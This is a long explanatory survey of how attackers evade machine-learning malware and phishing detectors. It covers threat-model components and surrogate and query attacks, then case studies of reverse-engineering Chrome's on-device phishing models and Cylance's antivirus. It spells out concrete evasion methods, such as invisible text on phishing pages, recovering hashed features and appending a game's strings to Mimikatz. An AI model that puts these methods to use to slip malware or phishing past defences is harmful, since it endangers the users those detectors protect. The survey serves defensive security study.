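# Threat modelling for machine-learning detectors when attackers have studied the features

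## How a learned detector works and what an attacker can know about it

A detector is a system that labels a file, message, web page or piece of network activity as malicious or benign. Older detectors search each new file for signatures, which are strings of code from earlier attacks, so a small change to the code defeats them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how this weakness led to the use of machine learning in malware scanners, spam filters and intrusion detectors. A model trained on many labelled examples can detect variants of an attack that have no signature yet.

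Someone who learns which properties of a file a trained model uses can change those properties while keeping the file harmful. This is called evasion, and it is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first studies to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a simple learned filter and leave it readable. To judge how well a detector will hold up, a defender therefore needs a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and costs. Knowledge is the hardest of these to determine, because attackers can add to it by probing a product, copying it or taking it apart.

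### From file to verdict

A detector's model works on numbers, so when a Windows program arrives as an email attachment, other software first measures the program and lists the results. Each measured property is a feature, and together they make up the feature set. One example is EMBER, a public feature format from 2018 that many academic studies share. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), EMBER covers the file's size, the number of functions it imports and exports, whether it carries a digital signature, several header fields and a histogram of byte values. A successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), offers an updated format, data on more than 3.2 million files and 14 trained classifiers. All of this is public, so attackers who want to guess a commercial vendor's features can start from it, although the vendor may use different ones.

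EMBER's features are static, meaning the software extracts them from the file without running it. A dynamic detector runs the program in a sandbox, a sealed test machine, and records what it does. *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) studNotably examines dynamic detectors whose features are the sequence of API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system.

The model computes a score from the list of features, and the detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. The decision boundary separates the combinations of features that the detector flags from those it passes.

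Large services rarely run their most thorough model on every file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a common three-phase arrangement. A fast signature check removes the obvious cases. A router then identifies the type of each remaining file and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as a PDF scanner, which does the computationally heavy analysis. This saves money, but a mistake by the router can keep a malicious file away from the one scanner that would have caught it. A human analyst may also examine suspicious files after the automatic checks.

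### Why the threshold stays high

Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. An ordinary computer has far more harmless files than malicious ones, so even a tiny error rate on them produces many false alarms.

According to its makers, the original EMBER model flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign files and caught more than 92.99% of malicious ones. Suppose a company uses a similar model to scan a million new files a day, of which a hundred are malicious. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its security staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 93 true ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alarms would be false. If lowering the threshold let the model catch 99 of the hundred malicious files but raised the false-alarm rate to 1%, the company would catch six more malicious files a day and receive about 9,000 more false alarms.

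Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason malware classifiers often use conservative thresholds. They also point out that these thresholds leave an opening for attackers. Some malicious and benign files have the same features, so even a perfect model would make errors, and a conservative threshold lets the doubtful cases through. An attacker therefore only has to make malware look doubtful.

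### A toy detector

A made-up detector with four yes-or-no features makes the rest easier to follow. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{packed} + 1.5 \times \text{unsigned} + 1 \times \text{network} - 3 \times \text{vendor text}$$

A packed program is compressed or encrypted and restores itself when it runs. An unsigned program lacks a publisher's digital signature. "Network" means that the program uses the network, and "vendor text" means that the file contains text from a trusted software company. The detector flags any program that scores 2 or more.

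A piece of malware with the first three properties scores 4.5, and the detector flags it. The malware's author then adds the vendor's text, which lowers the score to 1.5. The file now passes, and the program does what it did before.

The weight of −3 is a mistake, but a typical one for a model to learn. Text of this kind appeared mostly in benign programs in the training files, so the model treats it as evidence that a file is benign. Anderson and colleagues describe evasion as a search for features that are associated with benign files but do not cause benign behaviour. The defender cannot fix the problem by moving the threshold. Lowering it to 1.5 would catch the new version, but it would also flag every harmless program whose only suspicious feature is being unsigned, since that also scores 1.5. An attacker who expects the threshold to move will also lower the score further than the current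 threshold requires. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume that a sensible attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below the threshold.

All this took the attacker no effort because they already had the formula. Suppose instead that the attacker knows the four features but has label-only access, meaning the detector labels each submission "malicious" or "benign" without giving a score. The attacker tries one change at a time.

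| Change to the flagged sample | Score (hidden from the attacker) | Label returned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | malicious |
| Unpack it | 2.5 | malicious |
| Sign it | 3 | malicious |
| Remove the network use | 3.5 | malicious |
| Add the vendor text | 1.5 | benign |

An attacker who saw scores could work out every weight from these five submissions by subtraction, but one who sees only labels learns very little beyond the fact that the vendor text works. Unpacking the file brought its score to within about half a point of the threshold, yet the detector returned the same label as for the unchanged file.

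The attacker can map the whole boundary with at most 16 labels, one for each combination of the four features. From these, the attacker would learn that the detector flags a file without the vendor text if it is packed, or if it is both unsigned and uses the network, and passes every other file. The attacker could not learn that "packed" weighs exactly 2, because many other sets of weights produce the same 16 labels, but has no use for the exact weight.

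Real detectors have too many features for this kind of enumeration. Anderson and colleagues mention an Android model with 545,333 yes-or-no features. Even against the toy detector, the search is harder for an attacker who does not know the features. If there are a hundred possible edits and only the one to the vendor text matters, finding it by trying edits in random order takes about fifty submissions on average. If escape required two particular edits together, each useless alone, the attacker would have up to 4,950 pairs to try.

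Hiding the score keeps attackers from seeing directly whether an edit brings a file closer to evading the detector, but they can estimate this in other ways. Anderson and colleagues report that Dang and others attacked PDF detectors using only labels. Dang's team counted how many edits a file needed before its label flipped, used that count as a substitute score, and got every test file through. Anderson's team also used only labels, against a Windows model, and their evasion rate for ransomware was 12%. They attributed their low rates to having so little information, but that can't fully explain the gap, because both teams had only labels. Dang's team also had a separate test to check that each altered file was still malicious, which Anderson's team lacked, and the file formats and detectors were different.

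### The parts of a threat model

Biggio and Roli divide the description of an attacker into goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.

The attacker considered here wants malicious inputs labelled benign while the detector otherwise works as usual, which is called an integrity violation. Other attackers may want to swamp the detector with errors until its owner switches it off, or to extract private information from it. Goals also differ in scope, since an attacker may need a single file to reach a single person or may want any of ten thousand files to reach anybody.

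Capability covers what the attacker can change. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can corrupt the model before it is deployed, which is called poisoning. Evasion requires control only over the input, and the attacker's capability set is limited to changes that preserve the input's harmful function. In the toy case, removing the network use would defeat the purpose of a program meant to send stolen passwords to the attacker.

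Strategy is the choice among those changes. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimisation:

$$\mathcal{D}^\star \in \arg\max_{\mathcal{D}' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D})} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}', \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the attacker's original samples, $\Phi(\mathcal{D})$ for every version the capability set can produce from them, $\theta$ for what the attacker knows, and $\mathcal{A}$ for how well a given version serves the attacker's goal. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of Android malware often introduce a new capability set and a new strategy together. If the attack then succeeds more often, nobody can tell whether the improvement came from a better strategy or a larger capability set.

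A weak attack can also make a detector look strong. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a PDF malware detector of their own design and got only 0.025% of malicious files past one version of it. They attributed this resistance to the model's nonlinear form. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear models. Attacks that followed the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, later defeated nonlinear PDF detectors too, including in work by Šrndić and Laskov themselves.

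### What the attacker may know

Biggio and Roli write an attacker's knowledge as $\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is now the training data, not what it stood for earlier, $\mathcal{X}$ is the feature set, $f$ is the learning algorithm and $w$ is the trained parameters. Biggio and colleagues had earlier listed a fifth component, feedback from the deployed detector, which is worth splitting into scores and labels. The three-phase scanner that Nasr and colleagues describe shows that the list should also include the surrounding pipeline.

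| What the attacker knows | In the toy detector | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature set | The four properties | How much each one counts, and in which direction |
| Training data | The files behind the weights | The weights, though the attacker may get close by training |
| Model type | The score is a weighted sum | What goes into the sum |
| Parameters | 2, 1.5, 1, −3, and the threshold | What the other layers do |
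| Scores | 4.5 for this sample | The reason for it |
| Labels | "Malicious" for this sample | The distance to the threshold |
| Surrounding pipeline | A signature check runs first | How the model decides |

An attacker who knows the features does not necessarily know the boundary, although people often confuse the first and fourth rows. If training had given the four toy features weights of 1, 1, 3 and −0.5, the same malware would score 5. Adding the vendor text would lower the score only to 4.5, so the trick would fail. An attacker with the feature list knows which features to try changing, but must still find out which changes work.

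It is almost impossible for an attacker to know nothing about the features. Biggio and Roli give the example of a detector that only monitors what programs do when they run. An attacker who pads the file with code that never executes doesn't change anything this detector measures, and so learns nothing from its output. An attacker who makes any progress therefore has at least a rough idea of what kind of features the detector uses.

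The usual labels obscure these distinctions. "White-box" should mean full knowledge of the model and its parameters, and "black-box" should mean access only to its outputs. Yet Anderson and colleagues classify attacks that use only the score as "white-box". They also describe a "black-box" attack by Hu and Tan that requires the attacker to know the complete feature set, and the "black-box" attacker in *Tarallo* knows that the detector reads API calls. A claim that a detector resists black-box attack therefore means little until someone fills in the rows of the table for that attacker. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers describe attacker knowledge, would add rows for computing resources and for training code and settings.

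### Practising on a stand-in

An attacker who lacks the detector's parameters can train a surrogate, a private stand-in for the real detector. In Biggio and Roli's standard case, the attacker knows the feature set and the type of model but has neither the training data nor the weights. The attacker collects files from a similar source, labels them, perhaps with the target's own outputs, and trains the surrogate on them. The attacker can then inspect the surrogate fully and test evasion attempts on it as often as needed without alerting anyone.

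A transfer attack takes an evasive file made against the surrogate and uses it on the real target. It works when both models have learned the same regularities. In the toy case, the attacker gathers thousands of ordinary and malicious programs and trains a weighted sum on the four features. The surrogate's weights will not exactly match the real detector's 2, 1.5, 1 and −3, but if vendor text is rare in malware everywhere, the surrogate's weight for it will also be negative, and one submission to the real detector is enough to check.

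A query attack searches by repeatedly submitting trials to the target itself. It needs no surrogate, but it has a query budget, which is the number of trials the attacker can make, limited by money, time or the defender's attention. Attackers can also combine queries with a surrogate. *REPLICANT* learns on a surrogate how to alter Android malware and when a query is worth making, then queries a target that returns only labels. The surrogate can use different features from the target, which let McFadden and colleagues measure how well the attack works when the attacker has guessed the features wrong.

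### Feature space and problem space

In the toy example, adding the vendor text only meant changing a 0 to a 1, but a real attacker has to edit a program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this difference. The problem space contains real objects $z$, such as programs or PDFs, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers $x$ that the model receives. Feature extraction is a function $\varphi$ from the problem space to the feature space, $\varphi(z) = x$. The attacker can often work out a change $\delta$ that would move $x$ across the boundary, but $\varphi$ usually cannot be inverted. There may be no working program whose features are exactly $x + \delta$, and if there is one, the attacker can't tell from the numbers how to write it.

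Real edits also have side effects. Suppose a second toy sample is packed, uses the network and is signed, which gives it a score of 3. Adding the vendor text would lower the score to 0 if nothing else changed. But editing a signed file normally breaks the signature, so the file counts as unsigned and scores 1.5. Pierazzi and colleagues write the result as $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ stands for features that change only because the object must remain valid. These side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and in software they are generally impossible to calculate in advance.

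An attack in the problem space has to satisfy four conditions. The first is that the changes are available, meaning the attacker can make them automatically. Android attacks commonly only add code, because removing code risks breaking the malware.

An altered program must also keep its original behaviour, because a file that evades the detector but no longer works is not a successful attack. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers run both through a set of tests and compare the results. In *Tarallo*, up to 99% of the altered samples evaded detection, but only 89% kept their original behaviour.

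Another constraint is plausibility, which means that the altered object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers often have to ask human experts to judge this. This constraint brings the analyst into the threat model, but it limits the attacker only to the extent that someone inspects the object.

Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, the clean-up that software may do before the model gets its numbers. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier Android attack on this ground because it added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares the permissions the app requests, and a defender could find and remove permissions that the app never uses. Similarly, if the toy attacker hides the vendor text in a part of the file that nothing reads, a defender can undo the attack by discarding unread parts.

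Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker altering malware needs only to preserve the program's behaviour and get past the model. The change doesn't have to be small, so the attacker may rewrite half the file. Research on images usually does require a small change, because the altered picture should look the same to a human viewer.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove two results about what a defender can learn from analysing the features alone. First, an evasive object can exist only if there is a solution in feature space within the attacker's constraints. So if no permitted combination of features gets past the model, no real file will either. Second, a solution in feature space guarantees a real evasive object if we also assume that the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value without side effects. That is roughly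 true of pixels and seldom true of programs. Suppose the toy detector's owner drops the vendor text from the formula. Evasion is still possible in feature space, since an unpacked, signed program that uses the network scores only 1. But the attacker now needs a signing certificate, which is harder to get than a line of text.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. The one that people still cite is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a leaked design is much slower and more expensive to replace than a key.

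Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and say that a defender should assume the attacker knows the inner workings of the defence. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract it.

A detector fits this scheme badly because by default it has no key, the one small place where a cipher's designers deliberately put the secret. The information its owner would rather not publish is spread over the whole product, without anyone having chosen where, and none of it passes both tests. The threshold is easy to change, but trial submissions reveal it, and every change means more missed malware or more false alarms. Each answer also leaks a little about the weights. Retraining replaces them, but a model retrained on the same sort of data learns much the same regularities, so old evasive files may still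 work. The feature set is harder to infer from the answers, but replacing it takes by far the most work.

Defenders can try adding a secret key to the detector. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier that passes its data through a transformation that depends on a secret key, while every other detail is public. It acknowledges that keeping the key secret is not trivial. Google, working with Nasr and colleagues, later added a secret key to one of Gmail's models.

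Without a key, the cautious course is to test against an attacker who knows everything, as Pierazzi and colleagues did, citing Kerckhoffs. A detector that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, but the reverse does not hold. McFadden and colleagues object that real attackers seldom have the training data, the features or the scores, so attacks that rely on them are unrealistic. This is a fair objection to using such attacks to estimate risk, but it does not justify a defence that relies on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only what a defence may depend on, and a defender deciding what to fix first also needs some idea of how much a given attacker has found out. Biggio and colleagues offer a workable middle position, which is to assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm, and to justify case by case anything else assumed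 to be secret.

A vendor can keep a detector's weights secret by running the model on its own server and returning only a label. If the model runs on customers' computers, an attacker can get a copy by installing the product.

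## Chrome's phishing filter, a model shipped to every user

Google's Chrome browser includes a phishing detector that runs on the user's computer. Researchers reverse-engineered it in four studies published between 2016 and 2024. The studies cover several versions, so they also give some idea of how long knowledge of one version stays useful.

A phishing page imitates a trusted page, such as a bank's login page, to collect visitors' passwords. Browsers keep a blocklist of known phishing addresses, but somebody has to find a page before its address can go on the list. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before a blocklist covers it. Phishers also use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to the automated crawlers that look for phishing and the phishing page to victims. A model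 inside the browser can in principle avoid both problems, because it examines the page the user receives as soon as it loads.

Shipping the model to every user also gives it to phishers. They can run it under a debugger, read its parameters from memory and score thousands of draft pages offline. Google never receives these drafts, so it can't count, record or refuse them as it could if they were scored on its servers.

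### From page to score

*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) describes how the filter worked in Chrome 45. It was a local version of a model that Google ran on its own servers. Google trained that model on about ten million web addresses from the previous three months. Liang and colleagues note that it took at most 150 addresses a week from any one domain. Attackers therefore had little chance of poisoning the training data and had to evade the finished model instead.

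When a user opened a page whose address was not on a blocklist, Chrome measured features of the address, of the page's structure and of its text. The structural features included whether the page had a password box and what share of its links led to other sites. The text features were words and phrases of up to five words. The model combined all these in 2,130 rules:

$$x = w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i \prod_{j} v_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}$$

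Each $v_{ij}$ is the value of one feature, between 0 and 1, and each $w_i$ is the weight of one rule. A rule multiplies the values of one to four features, so it adds nothing to the total if any of them is missing from the page. The first weight, $w_1$, is a constant. The second formula converts the total $x$ into a score between 0 and 1, and Chrome's threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0. The model is the same as the toy detector, except that it multiplies features and has about two thousand more terms.

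According to Liang and colleagues, when a page scored above the threshold, Chrome sent its address to Google's servers, which could run their own analysis, and blocked the page only if the servers confirmed that it was phishing. Pourmohamad and colleagues say that later versions warn the user and report the page at the same time. In both accounts, Chrome reports only pages that score above the threshold, so a phisher who gets a page below it also avoids the more thorough check on the server.

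### Recovering the rules

Google had tried to hide what the rules measured. Chrome stored the model's weights in readable form but stored each feature only as a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length code computed from text. Nobody can practically work backwards from a hash to the text. But the same text always produces the same hash, so Chrome could recognise features by hashing what it found on a page and looking for matches in the model. An attacker can identify features in the same way by hashing guesses.

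Liang's team used a debugger to read the rules, weights and hashes from a running copy of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. They found 1,009 distinct features. They identified 14 of them from the program's code and had to guess the other 995. They hashed lists of domain names, the addresses of old phishing pages and large collections of text in seven languages, and tried combinations of up to eight letters. This recovered 426 of the 563 features that came from addresses and links, and 375 of the 432 words and phrases. The text collections alone gave them 292 of the phrases in under nine hours.

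With these features, the team could fully decode 1,807 of the rules, or 84.8%. They knew at least one feature in another 9.2% and none in the remaining 6.0%. Of the 100 rules that lowered a page's score the most, which matter most to a phisher, the team had decoded 77 completely and 21 in part.

Longer phrases would have been harder to find by trying combinations of letters, but Liang and colleagues doubt they would have helped much. A phrase is useful as a feature only if it appears on real pages, and an attacker can collect real pages and hash every phrase on them. Lei, Chen and colleagues later did roughly this in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020). Using text and links from phishing and legitimate sites, they recovered 878 of the 995 features in about 12 hours, half the time the earlier team had needed.

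### Evasion with the rules in hand

Liang's team took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public collection of reported phishing sites, and tried to get them past the filter in two ways. In one test they added features with negative weights, and in the other they removed features with positive weights. All 100 pages opened in Chrome without a warning in both tests.

One of the pages imitated Chase Bank's login page and scored 0.9986, which corresponds to a total $x$ of about 6.6. The team added six phrases, which lowered the score to 0.2784 and the total to about −1.0. That is a drop of about 7.5, or 1.25 per phrase on average. Most pages needed fewer changes. When the team added only phrases, a page needed 3.7 on average and never more than 17. When the team added only structural features, a page needed 2.2 on average.

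Removing features was harder because one feature can appear in both rules with positive weights and rules with negative ones, so deleting it may switch off a rule that was helping the phisher. The team wrote a script that removed features from a page and recalculated the score, which anyone with a copy of the model can do. No page needed more than five removals. For the Chase page, they disguised four terms, for example by making a singular word plural, and the score fell to 0.4591.

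Google's developers had discussed such attacks on their server-side model years earlier and considered them limited or expensive. They reasoned that a phisher could not disguise a page and still have it look and work like the original. But the filter took its phrases from the page's code, so a phisher could change the score by adding text in the same colour as the background, which the victim would not see.

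Liang and colleagues found no complete remedy. Closing the source or obfuscating the code would slow an attacker down, but the model would still have to run on a machine the attacker controls.

### What each degree of knowledge was worth

Lei's team attacked Chromium 72, which came 27 versions after the Chrome that Liang's team had studied. Both teams report 2,130 rules, 563 address and link features and 432 phrases, so Google had probably not changed the feature list between those versions, although it may well have changed the weights.

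Lei and colleagues compared three attackers to find out how much a phisher needs to know. One knew the rules and the weights, another knew only the rules, and the third knew neither. All three could submit unlimited pages and see the exact score each time, because the team had added a line to Chromium that printed it. The team calls the third attacker "black-box", but this attacker still had unlimited access to scores, which a server could withhold. The team also used a general idea of what phishing filters measure to choose this attacker's edits.

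The attackers had to leave a page's address unchanged, and the altered page had to look and work as before. The team compared screenshots from before and after the changes and found no difference in any pixel.

The filter flagged only 305 of the 3,000 phishing sites the team collected, so about nine in ten evaded it without any modification. The team used the 305 flagged sites for the attacks. The two right-hand columns below give averages for the 131 pages that had scored between 0.9 and 1.

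| Attacker sees scores and also knows | Pages that got past the filter | Features changed | Time per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 1.65 | 91 ms |
| Rules only | 305 of 305 | 6.91 | 166 ms |
| Neither | 298 of 305 by altering existing parts of the page | 7.54 | 245 ms |

The attacker without the rules got the last seven pages through by adding new parts at random and keeping those that lowered the score. This took between 543 and 1,032 additions per page but still less than a second. All three attackers reached 100%. Knowing the weights saved work because the attacker could pick the one or two changes that mattered most, but against a local copy the extra work takes almost no time. If the model ran on a server, seven submissions instead of two would hardly attract attention, but a thousand might.

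Lei's team then tried the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender, without knowing how it worked internally. The test was small because TrafficLight had detected only 32 of the 305 original pages. It caught all 32 of the versions made with both the rules and weights, but missed 16 of the 32 made with the rules alone and 26 (81.25%) of the 32 made with neither.

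Each attack stopped as soon as Chrome's score fell below the threshold. The best-informed attacker crossed it with small changes chosen for Chrome's particular rules, while the others changed more of the page and so probably altered more of what TrafficLight measured. This does not mean that knowing less makes a better attacker, because one who knew everything about Chrome's model could also have continued past the threshold, as Biggio and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to do. The result shows that an evasive page tuned tightly to one detector may fail against another, which is a reason to run two different ones.

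Lei and colleagues also propose a defence called Pelican, which compares each new page with phishing pages the detector has recently caught. It recognised all 915 of their altered pages, but they compared each altered page with its own original. A phisher who practises offline never has to put the original on the web, so Pelican would help mainly when the phisher reuses a page that has already been caught.

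Lei's team also suggests removing rules that help attackers more than they help the filter. The team found 73 rules whose features appeared in no other rule, so a phisher could change those features without affecting other rules. Changing them was enough to get all 305 phishing pages past the filter. When the team switched off the 73 rules, the filter's verdict did not change on any of those pages or on 15,000 legitimate sites. These rules are the real-world equivalent of the toy detector's vendor text, but removing them weakens detection much less.

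### The image classifier

Google later added a model that judges pages by their appearance, and kept the older filter. In 2023 Miao, Feng and colleagues, again including Liang, tested the new model in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*.

Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to a neural network. The network produces 19 scores, one for benign pages and 18 for types of phishing. If any of the 18 phishing scores exceeds its own threshold, Chrome treats the page as suspected phishing. Google hashed the names of the types, but Miao and colleagues suspect that they correspond to commonly imitated companies such as Microsoft and Netflix.

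The simplest trick, adding invisible text, does not work against this model because the text does not appear in a screenshot. But the model was no harder to steal. It takes up only about 3 MB, and the team copied it from the browser's memory. Google had stored it in a compact format that does not support gradient calculations, so the team rebuilt it in a standard format and checked on 20 pages that both versions gave the same verdicts.

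The team used the gradient to find small changes to the 48-by-48 image that would bring every phishing score below its threshold. They then had to turn those changes into a real web page. Pierazzi and colleagues describe this step, from feature space back to problem space, as generally impossible to calculate. Here it was possible because each pixel of the small image is a weighted average of pixels in the large one. Many large images shrink to the same small one, so the team used an optimisation program to choose one whose changes would be hard to see. They then laid the changed pixels over the working page.

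The team modified 135 phishing pages that the image classifier had flagged, and all 135 then evaded it. An attack took 10.7 minutes on average on an ordinary laptop processor, far longer than the attacks on the older filter, but a phisher has to run it only once per page. Only 20 of the pages also had to be changed to evade the older filter, which suggests that the image classifier was catching many pages that the older one missed. For those 20, the team added invisible phrases, a method that Liang's team had used in 2016 and that still worked.

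All the experiments used a local web server and a modified copy of Chromium, so the results describe the models in the browser, not what Google's servers might have found by other means.

To test whether people would notice the changes, the team showed altered and original pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located the changes in 34% of the altered pages but also reported changes in 33% of the untouched ones, so they seem to have been mostly guessing.

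Miao and colleagues tried adversarial training, retraining the model on 50 of the altered pages, and it then detected all 85 of the others. They also tried blurring the screenshots to filter out small changes, and the original model then detected 92 of the 135. Both results are encouraging, but the team gives no false-alarm rate for either defence, and a model that flagged every page would also detect 85 out of 85. The team also did not attack the improved versions. Google would have to ship a retrained model to users too, so a phisher could copy it and repeat the ten-minute attack. Miao and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, and recommend that Google retrain the model regularly.

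### How long stolen knowledge lasts

Pourmohamad's team followed Chrome from version 79 in 2019 to version 108 in 2023. They found six versions of the older, text-and-structure model between September 2019 and April 2023, or about one every eight or nine months. Until September 2020, the threshold was hard-coded at 0.5. After that, Google sent a threshold with the model, first about 0.9, then 0.2, and later 0.5 again.

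Google could therefore change the model and the threshold without waiting for a new browser version. The filter might then flag a page that an attacker had adjusted to score just below the old threshold. But the scores changed along with the models, so a lower threshold did not necessarily mean a stricter filter. Pourmohamad and colleagues did not test evasive pages made for one version against the next, so how quickly such pages stop working has not been measured.

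The earlier studies suggest that some of an attacker's knowledge of the filter stays useful for years. The feature counts were the same in Chrome 45 and Chromium 72, and invisible phrases still worked in 2023, although Miao's team may have needed different phrases from those used in 2016. Weights probably go out of date faster. Lei and colleagues, for this reason, tested an attacker who knew the rules but not the weights, and that attacker still got every page past the filter.

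An attacker can steal each new version of the model. Lei's team recovered the features in about half a day, while new models come out months apart. The second time should be quicker, because an attacker who has kept the hashes of earlier guesses can look up any feature that Google has reused. The attacker also knows when the old copy is out of date, since the new model arrives on their computer. Frequent updates do help against phishers who reuse old pages without checking them.

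Many phishers did not need any of this. Pourmohamad's team put the filter's detection rate on real phishing sites at only 14%. When they visited 300 known phishing sites in May 2020, Chrome did not score 34% of them, sometimes because the model had failed to load and sometimes because measuring the page took longer than the half-second Chrome allows. A phisher who knows about the time limit can exploit it without knowing any of the model's rules. This is knowledge of the surrounding pipeline, and a better model would not fix the weakness.

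The team also checked whether Chrome's detections reached Google's blocklist, which protects Firefox and Safari users too. They set up harmless imitation phishing sites and opened them in Chrome. In 2020, only one of the 175 sites that nobody had reported to Google appeared on the list within a week.

The researchers told Google about these problems in February 2021. Google agreed with the findings about the filter's poor detection and said it was working on improvements, but its response did not address the fact that attackers could copy the filter. By April 2023, when Chrome was also using the image classifier, 57 of 105 unreported, uncloaked login pages reached the blocklist within a week. Only 4 of 70 cloaked pages did, and so did none of 70 pages that asked visitors to scan a code or click something before showing a login form.

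### Chrome since 2023

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would also use Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the user's computer, to look for tech-support scams. Google offered this to users who had turned on Enhanced Protection, Chrome's stricter security setting. The model extracts signs of the page's purpose, and Chrome sends these to Google's servers, which make the final decision.

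All four studies predate the language model, so how easily an attacker could mislead it is unknown. A phisher can still run the local model offline and see its output for a draft page. Leaving the verdict to the server is an improvement, because the phisher can't test a page against the server without sending data to Google. But Chrome runs the language model only on pages that show certain warning signs, and it checks for those signs locally. A phisher who learns the signs can try to build a page that avoids them and never reaches the server, as Liang's team did with the original filter.

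## Cylance and Proofpoint, two products studied from outside

Google publishes most of Chrome's code, but companies that sell security software usually keep their code and models private. In 2019 two small teams still learned enough about commercial detectors to get better scores for malicious inputs. One team reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus product, and the other used scores from email headers to copy part of Proofpoint's email filter. Both products give higher scores to safer inputs, the reverse of the detectors described so far.

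### Taking Cylance apart

CylancePROTECT, then owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to judge whether Windows programs were malicious. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at the small Sydney security firm got malware past it. One of them, Adi Ashkenazy, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they chose Cylance because it was well known, relied on machine learning more than most rivals did, and was easy to download. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product, but it was harder to obtain.

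The team started by switching on Cylance's detailed logging, which recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign. They tested Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing Windows passwords, after changing one byte of it. Cylance detected it with a score of −852.

To find out where this number came from, the team read Cylance's obfuscated code, along with patents and public talks about the product. One of these sources described the engine as an ensemble, meaning a group of models. The team found a component with a matching name in the code, which led them to the file containing the model. Cylance had encrypted this file, but the key was also in the product, because the product has to decrypt the model to use it.

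At first they didn't need the key. They wrote a small program that called Cylance's own scoring code, and it returned −0.852764 for the Mimikatz file, the same score as in the log. They could then score any file on their own computer as often as they liked.

The engine turned each program into a list of 7,000 features and passed the list through three matrices:

$$s = \sigma_3\big(C\,\sigma_2(B\,\sigma_1(A x))\big)$$

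Here $x$ is the list of features. Matrix $A$ reduces it to 256 numbers, $B$ turns those into another 256, and $C$ combines them into a score $s$ between −1 and 1. The nonlinear functions $\sigma$ let the model represent more than a weighted sum. The three matrices hold about 1.86 million weights, compared with 2,130 in Chrome's older filter. The team never had to work out what these weights meant, because it could exploit two simpler parts of the engine.

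One was a list of exceptions covering a few dozen families of programs that Cylance had decided to allow or block. For each family the engine stored a typical profile $c$, and it measured how far a new file's features $x'$ were from that profile:

$$d(x', c) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - c_i)^2}$$

If the distance was small enough, the exception overrode the neural network. The team considered making malware resemble an allowed program, but gave up the idea because the distance depended on thousands of features, some very hard to change.

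The other was the way the engine handled text. It hashed every piece of text in a file and looked for the hash in a table, much as Chrome does with phrases on a web page. Each match changed some of the 7,000 features. Text is easy to add to a program, but the hashes hid which text mattered. Liang's team had dealt with the same problem in Chrome by hashing large numbers of guesses. Skylight's researchers had a shortcut because one of the exceptions was named after a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had added the exception first and later retrained the model to classify the game correctly. If so, the model might have learned to treat the game's text as strong evidence that a program is harmless.

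They bought the game, extracted the text from its main program and added it to the end of the Mimikatz file. This raised the file's score from −852 to +999. They then cut the addition from about 5 MB to 60 KB by keeping only the text whose hashes appeared in Cylance's table.

They may have guessed wrong about how the bias arose, but the bias was real, and it is the same kind of mistake as the toy detector's weight for vendor text. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week. Such work may now be quicker. Elze (2026) argues in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* that language models are already useful for reverse-engineering defensive products.

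### How universal was the bypass?

Skylight called its method a universal bypass, meaning one simple change that would get almost any malicious program past the product. The firm had bypassed antivirus products before, but each time it had to tailor the change to one program.

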